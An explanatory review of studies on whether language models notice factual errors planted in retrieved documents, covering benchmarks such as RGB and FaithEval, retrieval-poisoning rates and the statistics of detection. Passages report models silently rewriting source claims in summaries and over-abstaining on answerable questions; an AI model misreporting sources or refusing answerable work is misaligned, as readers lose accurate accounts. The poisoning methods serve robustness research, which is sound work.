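# Whether language models detect factual errors planted in retrieved documents, and how this changes as more of the documents are false

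## How the tests work and what they count

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. It can answer many questions from that training alone, but the training stops at a certain date, and the model sometimes produces false statements that are worded confidently. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches documents for each question and places them in the model's prompt, and the model answers from them.

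A model that answers from retrieved documents can repeat their errors. In May 2024 a search engine showed users advice to put glue in their pizza sauce and to eat a rock every day. Pham and Tran (2026, *Don't Pick a Winner*) trace the advice to a forum joke and a satirical article, which the model had repeated faithfully. Researchers cannot easily measure how often models notice such errors on the live web, because nobody has a list of everything false on it. They therefore plant errors themselves, keep a record of each one and see what the model does.

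A test might ask, "In what year did the Sydney Opera House open?" Retrieval software converts the question and every stored passage into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts on similar subjects, and picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. In this example, it returns three passages. An encyclopedia entry dates the opening to October 1973. A travel guide also gave 1973, but the experimenter has changed the year to 1978. A biography of the architect, Jørn Utzon, mentions that he left the project in 1966, seven years before the opening. The prompt contains an instruction, the three passages and the question. The true answer is 1973, the planted value is 1978, and the false share is one third.

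The results depend a good deal on the instruction given to the model. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) used a prompt that told the model to answer only from the passages and otherwise to reply "Not enough information". *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) used a plain prompt for some tests and, for others, a prompt that told the model to look for contradictions. Telling the model to look for contradictions hints that something may be wrong, so the detection rate under that prompt is weak evidence of how often a chatbot would detect errors when its users give no such hint.

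### Planting errors and raising their share

The simplest edit swaps a name for another of the same type. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023), for example, replaces Michael Jordan with Kobe Bryant. When the edit changes a number, the experimenter also chooses the size of the error. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) shifts most figures by up to 20%, while one of Fasolino's examples changes 13,000 miles to 3,000. A negation reverses the claim without changing its names or figures, as in the statement that Barack Obama "was never the 44th President".

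Rule-based edits can leave inconsistencies in the text. One of Fasolino's altered contexts put the Eiffel Tower in "Madrid, Germany". Similarly, a rule that changes 1973 in the travel guide might overlook a later line about the building's fiftieth anniversary in 2023. A model that flags such a passage may have noticed only the clumsy edit, and might have missed the same falsehood in a better-written passage. Park and Lee therefore have a language model write the false passages. They take a sentence that states the true answer, replace the answer with a similar name of the same type, ask the model for a whole passage supporting the false sentence, and insert that passage at random among five retrieved documents.

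Planted errors can also be easier to catch than natural ones. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) studies a related task, turning questions into database queries. Its checks that relied on a language model's judgment withheld 70% to 90% of the answers with planted errors, but the scoring system as a whole withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model produced on its own. Detection rates for planted errors therefore probably overstate how often natural errors would be caught.

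In a sweep, the experimenter asks the same question with none, one, two and then all three passages altered, and keeps everything else fixed. The intended shares of false passages are therefore 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%, but the actual share can be lower when a passage contains nothing that the alteration rule can change. At 0%, every error the model flags is a false alarm. A closed-book test, which gives the model no documents, shows whether it can answer the question without them.

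Published studies vary the share of false documents over different ranges. Hong and colleagues stop at 35%. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, go from two true pieces of evidence and no misleading ones to two misleading pieces and no true ones, with irrelevant text around them. *TrustRAG* (2025) reports results at poisoning rates from 20% to 100%.

Pham and Tran prepare a right and a wrong version of the context for each question, then vary the share of questions that get the wrong version. At 50% false, half of the prompts hold the right answer and half hold the wrong one, but no prompt contains both. When a sweep instead varies the share of false passages within a single prompt, a prompt at 50% false does contain both. Two experiments with the same false share can therefore test quite different abilities.

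### What counts as noticing

A model flags an error when it explicitly points it out. Adoption means repeating the planted value in the answer. Correction means giving the true answer after a flag, and abstention means declining to answer. Some answers are wrong without containing the planted value. The opera house question could draw any of these:

| Answer | Flag? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1973. | No | Correct without a flag |
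| 1973. The guide's date of 1978 is wrong. | Yes | Correction |
| 1978. | No | Adoption |
| The sources disagree, but the guide is more detailed, so 1978. | Yes | Flag with adoption |
| The sources disagree, so the year is uncertain. | Yes | Flag with abstention |
| Not enough information. | No | Abstention |
| 1966. | No | Other wrong answer |

The 1966 comes from the sentence about Utzon's departure. A scorer who recorded only right and wrong would blame the planted date for it.

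Models often answer correctly without flagging an error. With one false passage among five documents and a plain prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini kept its correct answer in 75% of Park and Lee's cases from Natural Questions, a standard question set, and adopted the false one in 16%. When prompted to look for contradictions, it reported one in under 12% of the document sets that contained one. Orca 2, a 7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, kept 69% of its correct answers and reported 0.35% of the contradictions. The first test covered only questions the model had previously answered correctly, but this difference between the two groups can hardly explain gaps this large. A model may answer 1973 because two passages support it, because it learned that answer in training, or because it happened to rely on the encyclopedia.

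A model may fail to flag an error even when it knows the claim is false. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models false claims, first alone and then inside routine tasks whose instructions discouraged extra commentary. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims alone and 10.0% inside a task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 99.0% and 68.3%. These errors came from the user, not from retrieved documents, but the finding may also apply to RAG, where the prompt also gives the model a task with instructions.

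Whether a silent correction counts as a success depends on the task. In a summary it is a fault, because the reader wants to know what the source contains. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, accept a faithful summary with a separate disclaimer and treat an unannounced reversal of the source's claim as the worst failure. Abstaining does not show that a model rejected the error. In Fasolino's experiment, more than half of the answers counted as adopting the planted value quoted it and then declined to commit.

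### Two routes to an error

A planted date can conflict with the model's stored knowledge or with the other documents. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) calls the first a context-memory conflict and the second an inter-context conflict. Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReCon* that real prompts often contain both. The opera house prompt contains both kinds for any model whose training covered the building.

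A model's stored knowledge stays the same however many of the documents are false. If the model can produce the date 1973 without documents, it can still compare that date with the passages when all three give 1978. But this comparison also leads models to reject true news. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026), models read short news reports and judged whether the claim in them was true. After three identical reports, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 16% of false claims about facts it knew and only 11% of legitimate updates to such facts.

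Pham and Tran also find that the size of the conflict between a context and a model's own answer does not show which to believe. They measured how far a context shifted the probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave to the first word of its answer. Wrong contexts shifted them further than right ones on average. Among the wrong contexts, though, the shift was about the same whether the model's closed-book answer was right (0.375 on their scale) or wrong (0.367).

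If the passages describe a village library that appears in no training data, instead of the opera house, a model can detect a false date only by comparing them. A model that sides with the majority flags the false passage when one of the three is wrong, but flags the true one when two share the same false date. If all three share it, nothing in the prompt conflicts, and a careful human reader would not find the error either.

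Counting pairs makes this exact. If *m* of *k* documents are false and share one false value, then *m*(*k* − *m*) pairs disagree. For ten documents that is 21 pairs at 30% false, 25 at 50%, 21 again at 70% and none at 100%. The 30% and 70% cases look alike from inside the prompt. To choose a side the model needs some further assumption, and the natural one, that most documents are right, fails as soon as most of them are wrong. (If every false document gave a different date, disagreement would persist even at 100%. An experimenter who plants varied errors has set an easier test.)

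Models tend to favor claims that are repeated. Jin and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B leaned toward whichever evidence appeared more often. Schuster and colleagues tested 13 open models on fictional entities, so that stored knowledge could not help. The models preferred government and newspaper sources, but repeating a claim from a weaker source could reverse that preference. Metales and colleagues found that Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of lies about invented people after one report and 90% after three identical reports from different outlets. It accepted truths about them at nearly the same rates. For lies about facts in its stored knowledge, acceptance reached only 24% after three copies.

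Some models can discount copies when the prompt identifies them as copies, though few RAG prompts do. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 76% of the lies about invented people after reading three identical reports, but none when a note labeled the three as reprints of one wire story.

### How the scores move with the false share

Let *p* be the false share, *r* the detection rate or recall (the fraction of false documents that the model flags) and *f* the false alarm rate (the fraction of correct documents that it flags). Out of all documents, a fraction *rp* are false and flagged, and *f*(1 − *p*) are correct and flagged anyway. Precision is the fraction of flags that point to a real error:

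precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Accuracy is the fraction of documents that the detector classifies correctly. It adds the false documents flagged to the correct ones left alone:

accuracy = *rp* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *p*)

Suppose a detector always flags 60% of false documents and 10% of correct ones. If it checks 200 documents at *p* = 0.25, it flags 30 of the 50 false ones and 15 of the 150 correct ones. Its precision is 30/45, or 67%, and its accuracy is (30 + 135)/200, or 82.5%. The table compares this hypothetical detector with two that need no skill.

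| False share | Detector: precision | Detector: accuracy | Flag nothing: accuracy | Flag everything: precision and accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 90% | 100% | 0% |
| 25% | 67% | 82.5% | 75% | 25% |
| 50% | 86% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% | 60% | 0% | 100% |

The detector is the same in every row, yet its precision rises from 0% to 100% while its accuracy falls by a third. Taken alone, the two measures would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the model gets better at spotting errors as they multiply. Rising precision is therefore weak evidence of skill. This applies to the rise from 21% to 43% that Hong and colleagues recorded for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the share of false documents increased from 15% to 35%.

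By accuracy, flagging nothing beats this detector whenever the false share is below *f*/(*r* + *f*), here one seventh. Flagging everything beats it above (1 − *f*)/((1 − *f*) + (1 − *r*)), here about 69%. At 100% false even precision is useless, since any flag at all is correct. (The detector that flags nothing has no precision, because it has no flags to divide by.)

Real models tend toward these trivial strategies. On questions whose documents lacked the answer, Google's Gemma 7B replied "unanswerable" 52% of the time, the best result on Natural Questions among Park and Lee's models. It also gave that reply to 29% of the questions whose documents contained the answer. Llama 2 7B made that mistake on only 0.7% of the answerable questions, but it recognized only 2.8% of the unanswerable ones. *PRA-RAG* (2026) requires defenses against planted text to meet a minimum accuracy as well as lower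 the attacker's success rate, because a system that refuses every question would do the latter but be useless.

The false alarm rate is the harder of the two rates to measure, because an experimenter knows which errors were planted but not whether the rest of the text is correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an automatic checker on AI research papers and measured recall and precision separately. For recall, the researchers planted 90 mistakes, and the checker found 60.0% of them. For precision, people examined all 316 flags the checker raised on 60 papers and found that 83.2% were real errors. Without such a review, the flags are hard to interpret. In one trial in *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026), a model reported six errors, none of them planted, and nobody established whether the model had invented them or they were already in the source.

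Pham and Tran count a correct answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. They prove that the expected score of any fixed method also changes linearly with the share of wrong contexts, from its score when every context is right to its score when every context is wrong, provided that its behavior on each kind stays the same as the mix changes. A method that averaged +0.7 on right contexts and −0.6 on wrong ones would score +0.05 at an even mix, which is far from its average on either kind.

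Their method of mixing whole contexts guarantees that *r* and *f* stay constant as *p* changes. Both can change when the share of false passages varies within a single prompt. For example, suppose a model reads ten documents about the village library and always flags the minority date. When 30% of the documents are false, it flags all the false ones and none of the true ones (*r* = 1, *f* = 0), so its accuracy is perfect. At 70%, it flags only the true ones (*r* = 0, *f* = 1) and gets every document wrong. At 100%, all ten documents agree, so it flags nothing.

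## The RGB benchmark, where every document is false

When every retrieved document gives the same false answer, a model can only check that answer against its stored knowledge. Chen, Lin and colleagues included a test of this situation in their Retrieval-Augmented Generation Benchmark (RGB), introduced in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (posted in September 2023 and published at AAAI in 2024). Three of the benchmark's four parts cover irrelevant documents, unanswerable questions and questions that need several documents. The fourth, called counterfactual robustness, plants errors in the documents and has 100 questions in English and 100 in Chinese.

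### How the test works

The rest of RGB uses questions about recent news, so that models cannot answer them from training. For the planted errors, the team instead needed questions a model could already answer, so they prompted ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) to write questions whose answers it knew. Starting from a question about the 2022 Nobel Prize in medicine, for instance, ChatGPT produced one about the 2021 prize in literature, with the answer Abdulrazak Gurnah. The researchers checked the answers and retrieved documents for each question, then changed the answer by hand and replaced the corresponding parts of the documents. In their example, the documents give New York instead of Athens as the host of the 2004 Olympics.

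The model receives five documents, the question and a system prompt, which appears in full in the 2023 preprint. The prompt warns that the documents "may contain noisy or factually incorrect information" and gives three rules:

- If the documents contain the correct answer, give it.
- If they do not, decline with a fixed sentence about insufficient information.
- If some of them are inconsistent with the facts, write "There are factual errors in the provided documents" and give the correct answer.

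These rules overlap when all five documents are false. None of the documents contains the correct answer, so a model that declines to answer is following the prompt, but it gets no credit for detecting errors.

The error detection rate is the percentage of responses that contain the fixed sentence about factual errors. Since models often reword such sentences, the team also had ChatGPT judge whether each response identified an error. The error correction rate is the percentage of detected errors after which the model gave the right answer. One script in the benchmark's code, *An implementation for Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, calculates both the ChatGPT-judged detection rate and the correction rate. The correction rate is therefore a percentage of the detections that ChatGPT counted, and there can be very few of them.

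Chen and colleagues tested six models on RGB, but for this part they kept only those that answered more than 70% of the questions without documents. ChatGPT passed in both languages. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small open model from Alibaba, passed only in Chinese. These are the 2023 results, in percent:

| Model and language | Correct, no documents | Correct, false documents | Detection (exact sentence) | Detection (judged by ChatGPT) | Correction |
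|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, English | 89 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 57.14 |
| ChatGPT, Chinese | 91 | 17 | 1 | 3 | 33.33 |
| Qwen-7B-Chat, Chinese | 77 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 25.00 |

ChatGPT could answer 89 of the English questions correctly on its own but flagged an error in only seven, although the prompt had warned it of possible errors. Requiring exact wording hardly affected this count, since a judge that accepted other wordings found slightly fewer detections than the exact match did. On unanswerable English questions, by contrast, accepting other wordings raised ChatGPT's measured rate of declining from 24.67% to 45%.

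The correction rates are based on very few detections. ChatGPT's 57.14% in English is four corrections out of seven detections, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 90%. In Chinese, ChatGPT corrected one of the three errors it detected, and Qwen one of four. Most of the right answers came without the model flagging an error. Of ChatGPT's 17 right answers in Chinese, at most one followed a detection.

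This part of RGB also can't measure false alarms, because none of its questions come with unaltered documents. The 2023 detection rates are so low that the models clearly weren't flagging everything, but high rates from later runs are harder to interpret.

### Later runs of the same test

Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, returned to the test in March 2026 with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini. They gave the models either the five documents, as in the original test, or a knowledge graph made from those documents. The software for this, GraphRAG, has a language model extract the people, places, relationships and claims from a text, links them into a graph and summarizes the groups of closely related items. Their main results, in percent, were:

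| Model and input | Correct, no documents | Correct, false documents | Detection | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, documents | 93 | 9 | 7 | 57.14 |
| GPT-4o mini, documents | 96 | 71 | 77 | 100 |
| GPT-4o mini, graph, RGB prompt | – | 11.11 | 16.16 | 81.25 |
| GPT-4o mini, graph, GraphRAG's own prompt | – | 8 | 62.26 | 98.38 |
| GPT-4o mini, graph, told to use only the context | – | 0 | 62.62 | 0 |
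| GPT-4o mini, graph, told to use stored knowledge too | – | 35.35 | 100 | 85.85 |
| GPT-3.5, graph, told to use stored knowledge too | – | 24.24 | 94.94 | 95.74 |

GPT-3.5's three scores with false documents match the 2023 table exactly, so Amamou and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the test again. The comparison should still be fair, because RGB's maintainers revised some of its question files in March 2024 but not the ones with planted errors.

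GPT-4o mini detected 77% of the errors, while GPT-3.5 detected 7%. Sampling error on 100 questions is about eight points either way, too small to explain the difference. A difference in knowledge can't explain it either, because GPT-3.5 answered 93% of the questions correctly without documents and GPT-4o mini answered 96%. GPT-3.5 knew most of the answers but rarely used that knowledge to detect errors in the documents.

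The 100% correction rate is less reliable. If GPT-4o mini flagged 77 errors and corrected all of them, it should have at least 77 right answers, but its accuracy is 71%. Amamou and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, which may come from using different scorers or different runs for the two columns.

Replacing the documents with the knowledge graph, while keeping the RGB prompt the same, lowered GPT-4o mini's detection rate from 77% to 16.16% and its accuracy from 71% to 11.11%. The software built the graph from the same false documents, so it could not add the correct answers. The summaries may also have removed details that conflicted with the planted answer and had helped the model notice it, though nobody has tested this.

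A prompt that told the models to combine the graph with their stored knowledge raised detection to 94.94% for GPT-3.5 and 100% for GPT-4o mini. Amamou and colleagues wrote the prompt specifically for this task, in which every set of documents contains an error, so the high rates do not show that the models could tell false documents from true ones.

The accuracy of the final answers stayed low, at 24.24% and 35.35%. These figures do not fit the correction rates, because a model that flags every error and corrects 85.85% of them should answer correctly about 86% of the time.

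No published run of this test appears to include a model newer than GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI released in July 2024, so the 77% is probably a poor guide to models in late 2026. *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models in Biomedical NLP* (2024) also has a test called counterfactual robustness, in which up to 80% of the material is false, but it measures how well models perform the task, not whether they flag the errors.

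### Tests that reward following the document

*PRGB Benchmark* (Tan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) is a more detailed successor to RGB, but it no longer tests whether models detect errors. It measures whether a model can pick the relevant document out of distracting ones, combine facts from several documents and reason from them. Each key document is a template with a blank where the answer belongs. Software fills the blank with different values, three per question in the main experiments, and the right answer is whatever value the document now contains. A model that answers from stored knowledge therefore gets most of these questions wrong.

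One of their examples asks when Mozart performed the Turkish March. The relevant document gives November 9, 1786. In a distracting document, Bobby McFerrin, a singer born in 1950, performs the piece in October 1783. GPT-4o gave McFerrin's date, which Tan and colleagues count as choosing the wrong document. A model would have received no credit for pointing out that the date was impossible. On the English questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.89%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 82.96% and GPT-4.1 72.27%. These scores measure how well the models use documents, and a model could score high without ever noticing an error.

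*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) goes further and counts a model as right when it follows a document that contradicts common knowledge. For each of about 1,000 grade-school multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4o wrote several paragraphs of invented evidence for a wrong option. One question is why a tree branch floats on water. The invented evidence states that wood is magnetic and that early shipbuilders made use of this. The prompt tells the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context", so the expected answer is that wood is magnetic.

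GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the FaithEval questions correctly without a context and gave the expected false answer to 47.5% with one. ChatGPT's score fell similarly on RGB because it repeated errors from false documents, whereas GPT-4o lost points when it did not give the false answer in the context. Some of its other answers may have been wrong options that the context did not support. A reply that wood is buoyant would be scored as correct on RGB and incorrect on FaithEval.

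In another FaithEval task, which rewards flagging contradictions, Ming and colleagues joined an original context to an altered one and told the model to answer "conflict" if the two disagreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 94.4% of cases, GPT-4o in 93.2%, GPT-4o mini in 57.0% and GPT-3.5 Turbo in 14.4%. But when the researchers added this instruction to prompts with ordinary, consistent contexts, average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. RGB's prompt contains a similar warning, and nobody has measured whether it lowers accuracy in the same way.

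GPT-4o mini reported under 12% of the contradictions in Park and Lee's test, where one document in five was false, 57.0% in FaithEval, where half of the context was false, and 77% in RGB, where every document was false. The detection rate rises with the false share across these tests, but the questions, the prompts and the kind of flag also differ, and any of these could explain the order. RGB's questions in particular cover facts that the model almost always knew.

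### When a correction is a fault

*Harmful Factuality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a teacher who asks for a summary of a student's essay needs to know what the student got wrong. In its example, an essay calls Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A model misreports the essay if its summary says that the essay describes him as a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period, even though that description of Confucius is correct. The researchers make the same argument about law, medicine and scientific research, where a reader may need the original mistakes to analyze a document.

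The researchers planted errors in 1,000 Wikipedia texts by two methods. In the "hard" method, GPT-4o replaced a name with another of the same type. In the "soft" method, software added random noise to the list of numbers that represents a name and picked the word closest to the result, which might turn Einstein into Bohr. Models then summarized the texts, and a program checked whether each summary contained the planted name, the original name, both or neither. A summary counted as harmful factuality only if it contained the original name and not the planted one.

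GPT-4o silently restored the original name in 5.35% of cases with soft edits and 2.11% with hard ones. These rates are low mainly because summaries leave out most names. Among the names that appeared in some form, GPT-4o restored about 32% after soft edits and 10% after hard ones. The soft method can replace a name of several words with a single word, so some of its edits may be easier to notice. The original and replacement names appeared together in under 1% of all cases, so GPT-4o almost never told the reader about an error while summarizing. Larger models generally restored more names than smaller ones from the same family, and instructing the models to use only the given text cut the rate by about half.

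Newer models may do this less when the task is more tightly specified. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, 2026) gave nine open models short lists of facts about Czech and Slovak subjects and told them to turn the lists into sentences without changing any values. Some lists were true and others had swapped names, places or dates. The sentences were scored from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the lists, and scores were only 0.049 points lower for the false lists than for the true ones. The largest models, Qwen3.5 122B and gpt-oss-120b, scored 4.92 even on lists they had classified as false.

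Silent corrections still occurred. For example, Llama 4 Scout received 2013 as the year of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the true date. The size of the overall effect depends on which model does the scoring. The gap of 0.049 comes from Kimi K3's scores, which agreed fairly well with human ratings. DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview's scores agreed with them less and gave a gap of 0.177.

### Whether to follow or correct

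Much of this disagreement comes from the tests' different standards. RGB's standard suits questions about the world, such as which city hosted the 2004 Olympics, while Li and colleagues' suits questions about what a contract, a medical record or an essay contains.

FaithEval and PRGB also reward false answers for a methodological reason. If the documents were true, a right answer would not show whether the model had read them or remembered the fact. Altering the documents makes it possible to tell which it did. Success on these tests is therefore evidence that a model uses its context, which is valuable when the context is a company's private records or this morning's news. It does not mean that the model should accept a false claim in a document, such as that wood is magnetic.

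Questions about the world are harder when the document disagrees with the model and either could be right. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that RAG rests on the assumption that the documents supply knowledge the model lacks. A model that overrode every document it disagreed with would reject true updates, as Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly did in the news experiment by Metales and colleagues. It makes sense to consider whether the fact can change. Athens will always be the host of the 2004 Olympics, so a document that names New York is wrong, but a document that names an unfamiliar chief executive may be newer than the model's training data.

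A model can often avoid the choice by reporting what the source says and flagging the error. If all three passages about the Sydney Opera House give 1978, it can reply that the passages date the opening to 1978 but the building opened in 1973. RGB's ChatGPT judge should count this reply as both a detection and a correction. FaithEval's scorer accepts any response that mentions the expected answer. Li and colleagues' program would find both values, so it would not record harmful factuality.

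But the reply has to attribute the false value to the source. Li and colleagues describe a model that changed a claim that Kilimanjaro is the world's highest mountain to "Mount Everest, not Kilimanjaro". This includes both names, but a reader could not tell that the source had made the mistake. Attribution also limits the damage when the model is wrong, because the reader still sees the document's value and can check it. Including both values with attribution takes a sentence or two, so when software accepts only a single value, such as a year in a database field, its designers have to decide in advance whether they want the document's answer or the model's.

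## Picking out the altered documents when 15% to 35% are false

If some of the retrieved documents are still true, a model can find an error by comparing them, even when it does not know the answer. In 2023 Hong and colleagues measured how well text-davinci-003 does this as the share of false documents varied, by asking it to list the altered documents before answering. This model was an early version of GPT-3.5 that OpenAI withdrew in January 2024. They also tested Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), a much smaller question-answering model that they trained.

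### What the shares refer to

Each question came from Natural Questions and was paired with the five Wikipedia passages that the retrieval software ranked highest. To make a passage false, the researchers replaced the right answer with a random person, organization, place, date or number of the same type. They could do this only in the 50.67% of the 9,150 test passages that contained the answer. They altered each of these with a probability of 30%, 50% or 75%, so close to 15%, 25% or 35% of all passages were false.

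The three labels therefore approximate the applied shares, which are 14.96%, 25.22% and 37.93% on the test set. The last share is about three points above its 35% label.

About half of the passages do not give an answer. Among those that do, 30%, 50% and 75% are false at the three levels, so false answers outnumber true ones at the level labeled 35%. The errors are also placed at random. An average question has about 2.5 passages with the answer. If a question has two, the probability that both are false is 9%, 25% and 56% at the three levels, and the true answer then appears nowhere in the prompt. The false passages may still disagree with each other. *Discern and Answer* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a conference poster about the study, gives an example in which one passage credits the heliocentric theory to Leonardo da Vinci and another to Carl Sagan.

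### When documents do more harm than good

These are the percentages of the 1,830 test questions on which the answer exactly matched an accepted one:

| Model | No documents | 0% false | 15% | 25% | 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD | 14.7 | 63.3 | 47.7 | 40.0 | 30.6 |
| FiD with discriminator | – | 63.2 | 51.8 | 45.6 | 36.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 36.8 | 53.2 | 45.0 | 37.8 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5, listing altered passages first | – | 54.2 | 45.6 | 38.4 | 26.8 |
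| GPT-3.5, given the discriminator's list | – | 56.3 | 49.2 | 41.6 | 28.6 |

The discriminator is a small add-on to FiD that classifies passages as altered or not.

GPT-3.5 answered 36.8% of the questions correctly without documents. Unaltered documents raised its score to 53.2%, but documents with the highest false share lowered it to 24.2%. At 25% false, the documents still raised the score by one point, which is within sampling error. Linear interpolation between the last two columns suggests that documents stop helping when about 26% of all passages are false, or roughly half of the passages that give an answer. FiD answered far fewer questions without documents, so even the worst mix of documents raised its score.

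Hong and colleagues conclude that it is better to rely on stored knowledge alone when the documents are severely contaminated. To follow this advice, a system would need to estimate how many of its documents are false, so it would still have to detect errors.

When the errors are more convincing, retrieval starts to do more harm than good at a lower share of false passages. A name swap might change the founder of Victoria's Secret from Roy Raymond to Patrick Denham but leave his wife as Gaye Raymond. To avoid such inconsistencies, Hong and colleagues built a second set, MacNoise, in which GPT-4 rewrote the passages, making the founders John and Gaye Thompson. On a sample of 256 questions with 15% of the passages false, GPT-3.5 scored 40.2% with name swaps and 28.5% with the rewritten passages. It scored 32.0% without documents, so the rewritten passages were already doing more harm than good,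 although a gap of 3.5 points is small for a sample of this size.

### GPT-3.5 found half of the errors at every share

The detection prompt for GPT-3.5 said that some passages might contain wrong information and included one worked example of a list of altered passages. The next table compares GPT-3.5's lists with the discriminator's, in percent. For Natural Questions with name swaps, the 25% figures come from the full test set and the other two from the 256-question sample. TriviaQA is a collection of quiz questions.

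| Questions and errors | False share | GPT-3.5: precision | GPT-3.5: recall | Discriminator: precision | Discriminator: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, name swaps | 15% | 20.14 | 49.11 | 93.60 | 61.26 |
| | 25% | 32.32 | 50.98 | 95.77 | 64.82 |
| | 35% | 42.03 | 49.14 | 96.28 | 68.65 |
| Natural Questions, MacNoise | 15% | 17.72 | 50.89 | 97.58 | 63.35 |
| | 25% | 26.13 | 49.94 | 96.57 | 63.14 |
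| | 35% | 37.94 | 50.91 | 96.32 | 69.32 |
| TriviaQA, name swaps | 15% | 16.94 | 48.34 | 80.42 | 57.79 |
| | 25% | 24.85 | 48.08 | 90.20 | 58.04 |
| | 35% | 39.89 | 51.21 | 94.35 | 58.94 |

GPT-3.5's recall stays between 48% and 52% in every row, while its precision roughly doubles as the share of altered documents rises from 15% to 35%. On the full Natural Questions test set, its precision at the three shares was 20.98%, 32.32% and 43.42%.

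When 25% of the passages in the full test set were altered, GPT-3.5 flagged about 1,180 of the 2,308 altered passages and about 2,460 of the 6,842 unaltered ones, a false alarm rate of 36%. The discriminator flagged about 1,500 altered passages and 66 unaltered ones, a false alarm rate of about 1%.

GPT-3.5's precision in picking out altered documents rose from 20.98% when 15% of the documents were false to 43.42% when 35% were. This rise can be explained by the larger share of false documents, without any improvement in the model's ability to detect them. If its recall had stayed at 51% and its false alarm rate at 36%, its precision would have risen from about 20% to 43%.

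With the exact share of 37.93% instead of the rounded label, the fixed detector should have reached about 46%, which is more than GPT-3.5 achieved. This suggests that its skill declined slightly. To check this without knowing the recall at each share, one can write the precision formula in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (*r* / *f*) × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The ratio *r*/*f* compares how often the model flags a false passage with how often it flags a true one. It equals 1 if the model flags at random. The test-set precisions and exact shares give ratios of 1.51, 1.42 and 1.26, so GPT-3.5 was only a little better than chance throughout and closest to chance at the highest share of false passages. One would expect this decline if the model partly compares passages, because at that share most of the passages giving an answer are false.

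GPT-3.5 also flagged nearly the same number of passages however many were false. On the 256-question sample with name swaps, the average number of altered passages per five rose from 0.7 at the lowest share to 1.8 at the highest, but the number GPT-3.5 flagged, calculated from its precision and recall, rose only from about 1.8 to 2.1. The worked example may have encouraged this, since the one Hong and colleagues print lists two passages as altered. However, they rotated five examples with different numbers of errors, and did not test whether that number affected how many passages the model flagged.

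Fewer than half of GPT-3.5's flags were right at any of these shares. It would therefore have classified more passages correctly by flagging nothing.

### How the discriminator learned to find them

FiD's encoder converts the question and one passage at a time into lists of numbers. Its decoder then generates the answer from the lists for all the passages. Hong and colleagues attached the discriminator to the encoder. The discriminator is a single layer of calculations that uses the numbers for one passage to estimate the probability that the passage is altered.

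They trained the whole system on altered passages for Natural Questions, using the sum of three penalties:

- The first is large when the decoder gives a low probability to the right answer.
- The second is large when the discriminator classifies a passage wrongly.
- The third is large when the altered passages for a question do not score higher than the unaltered ones. It keeps the system from simply favoring "unaltered", the more common class.

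The training also changes the encoder, so the decoder receives some information about which passages may be false. This raised FiD's accuracy by 4.1, 5.6 and 5.8 points at the three shares of false documents and left it almost unchanged when every document was true.

The discriminator had advantages over GPT-3.5. It was trained on many thousands of passages altered by the same method as the test passages, whereas GPT-3.5 was given one example per prompt. The researchers also trained a separate version for each false share, so each version had learned roughly how common errors would be. They argue that a real system could estimate this share from a sample of the web.

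The discriminator judges each passage separately, so it cannot compare passages and has to rely on what FiD learned in training or on signs of editing within the passage. FiD answered few of the questions correctly without documents, so signs of editing probably explain much of the result. In a manual check of a sample of name-swapped passages, 27.5% had a name that did not fit the surrounding text, as in the "between 1652 and 1674 Buffalo Bills season".

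None of the MacNoise passages in that check had this fault, yet the discriminator trained on such rewrites did just as well. But the prompt told GPT-4 to write in "a completely different style" from the original, so a classifier could separate the rewritten passages from ordinary Wikipedia text by style alone. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their machine-written text may contain artifacts of this kind.

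They also argue that the discriminator did not depend on shortcuts, because the version trained on Natural Questions still worked on TriviaQA. This is weak evidence, since the TriviaQA passages also came from Wikipedia and had the same kind of name swap. A stronger test would use a different kind of error. When the researchers tried this, they found that the discriminator had to be trained on both name swaps and rewritten passages to handle both.

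### Giving GPT-3.5 the discriminator's list

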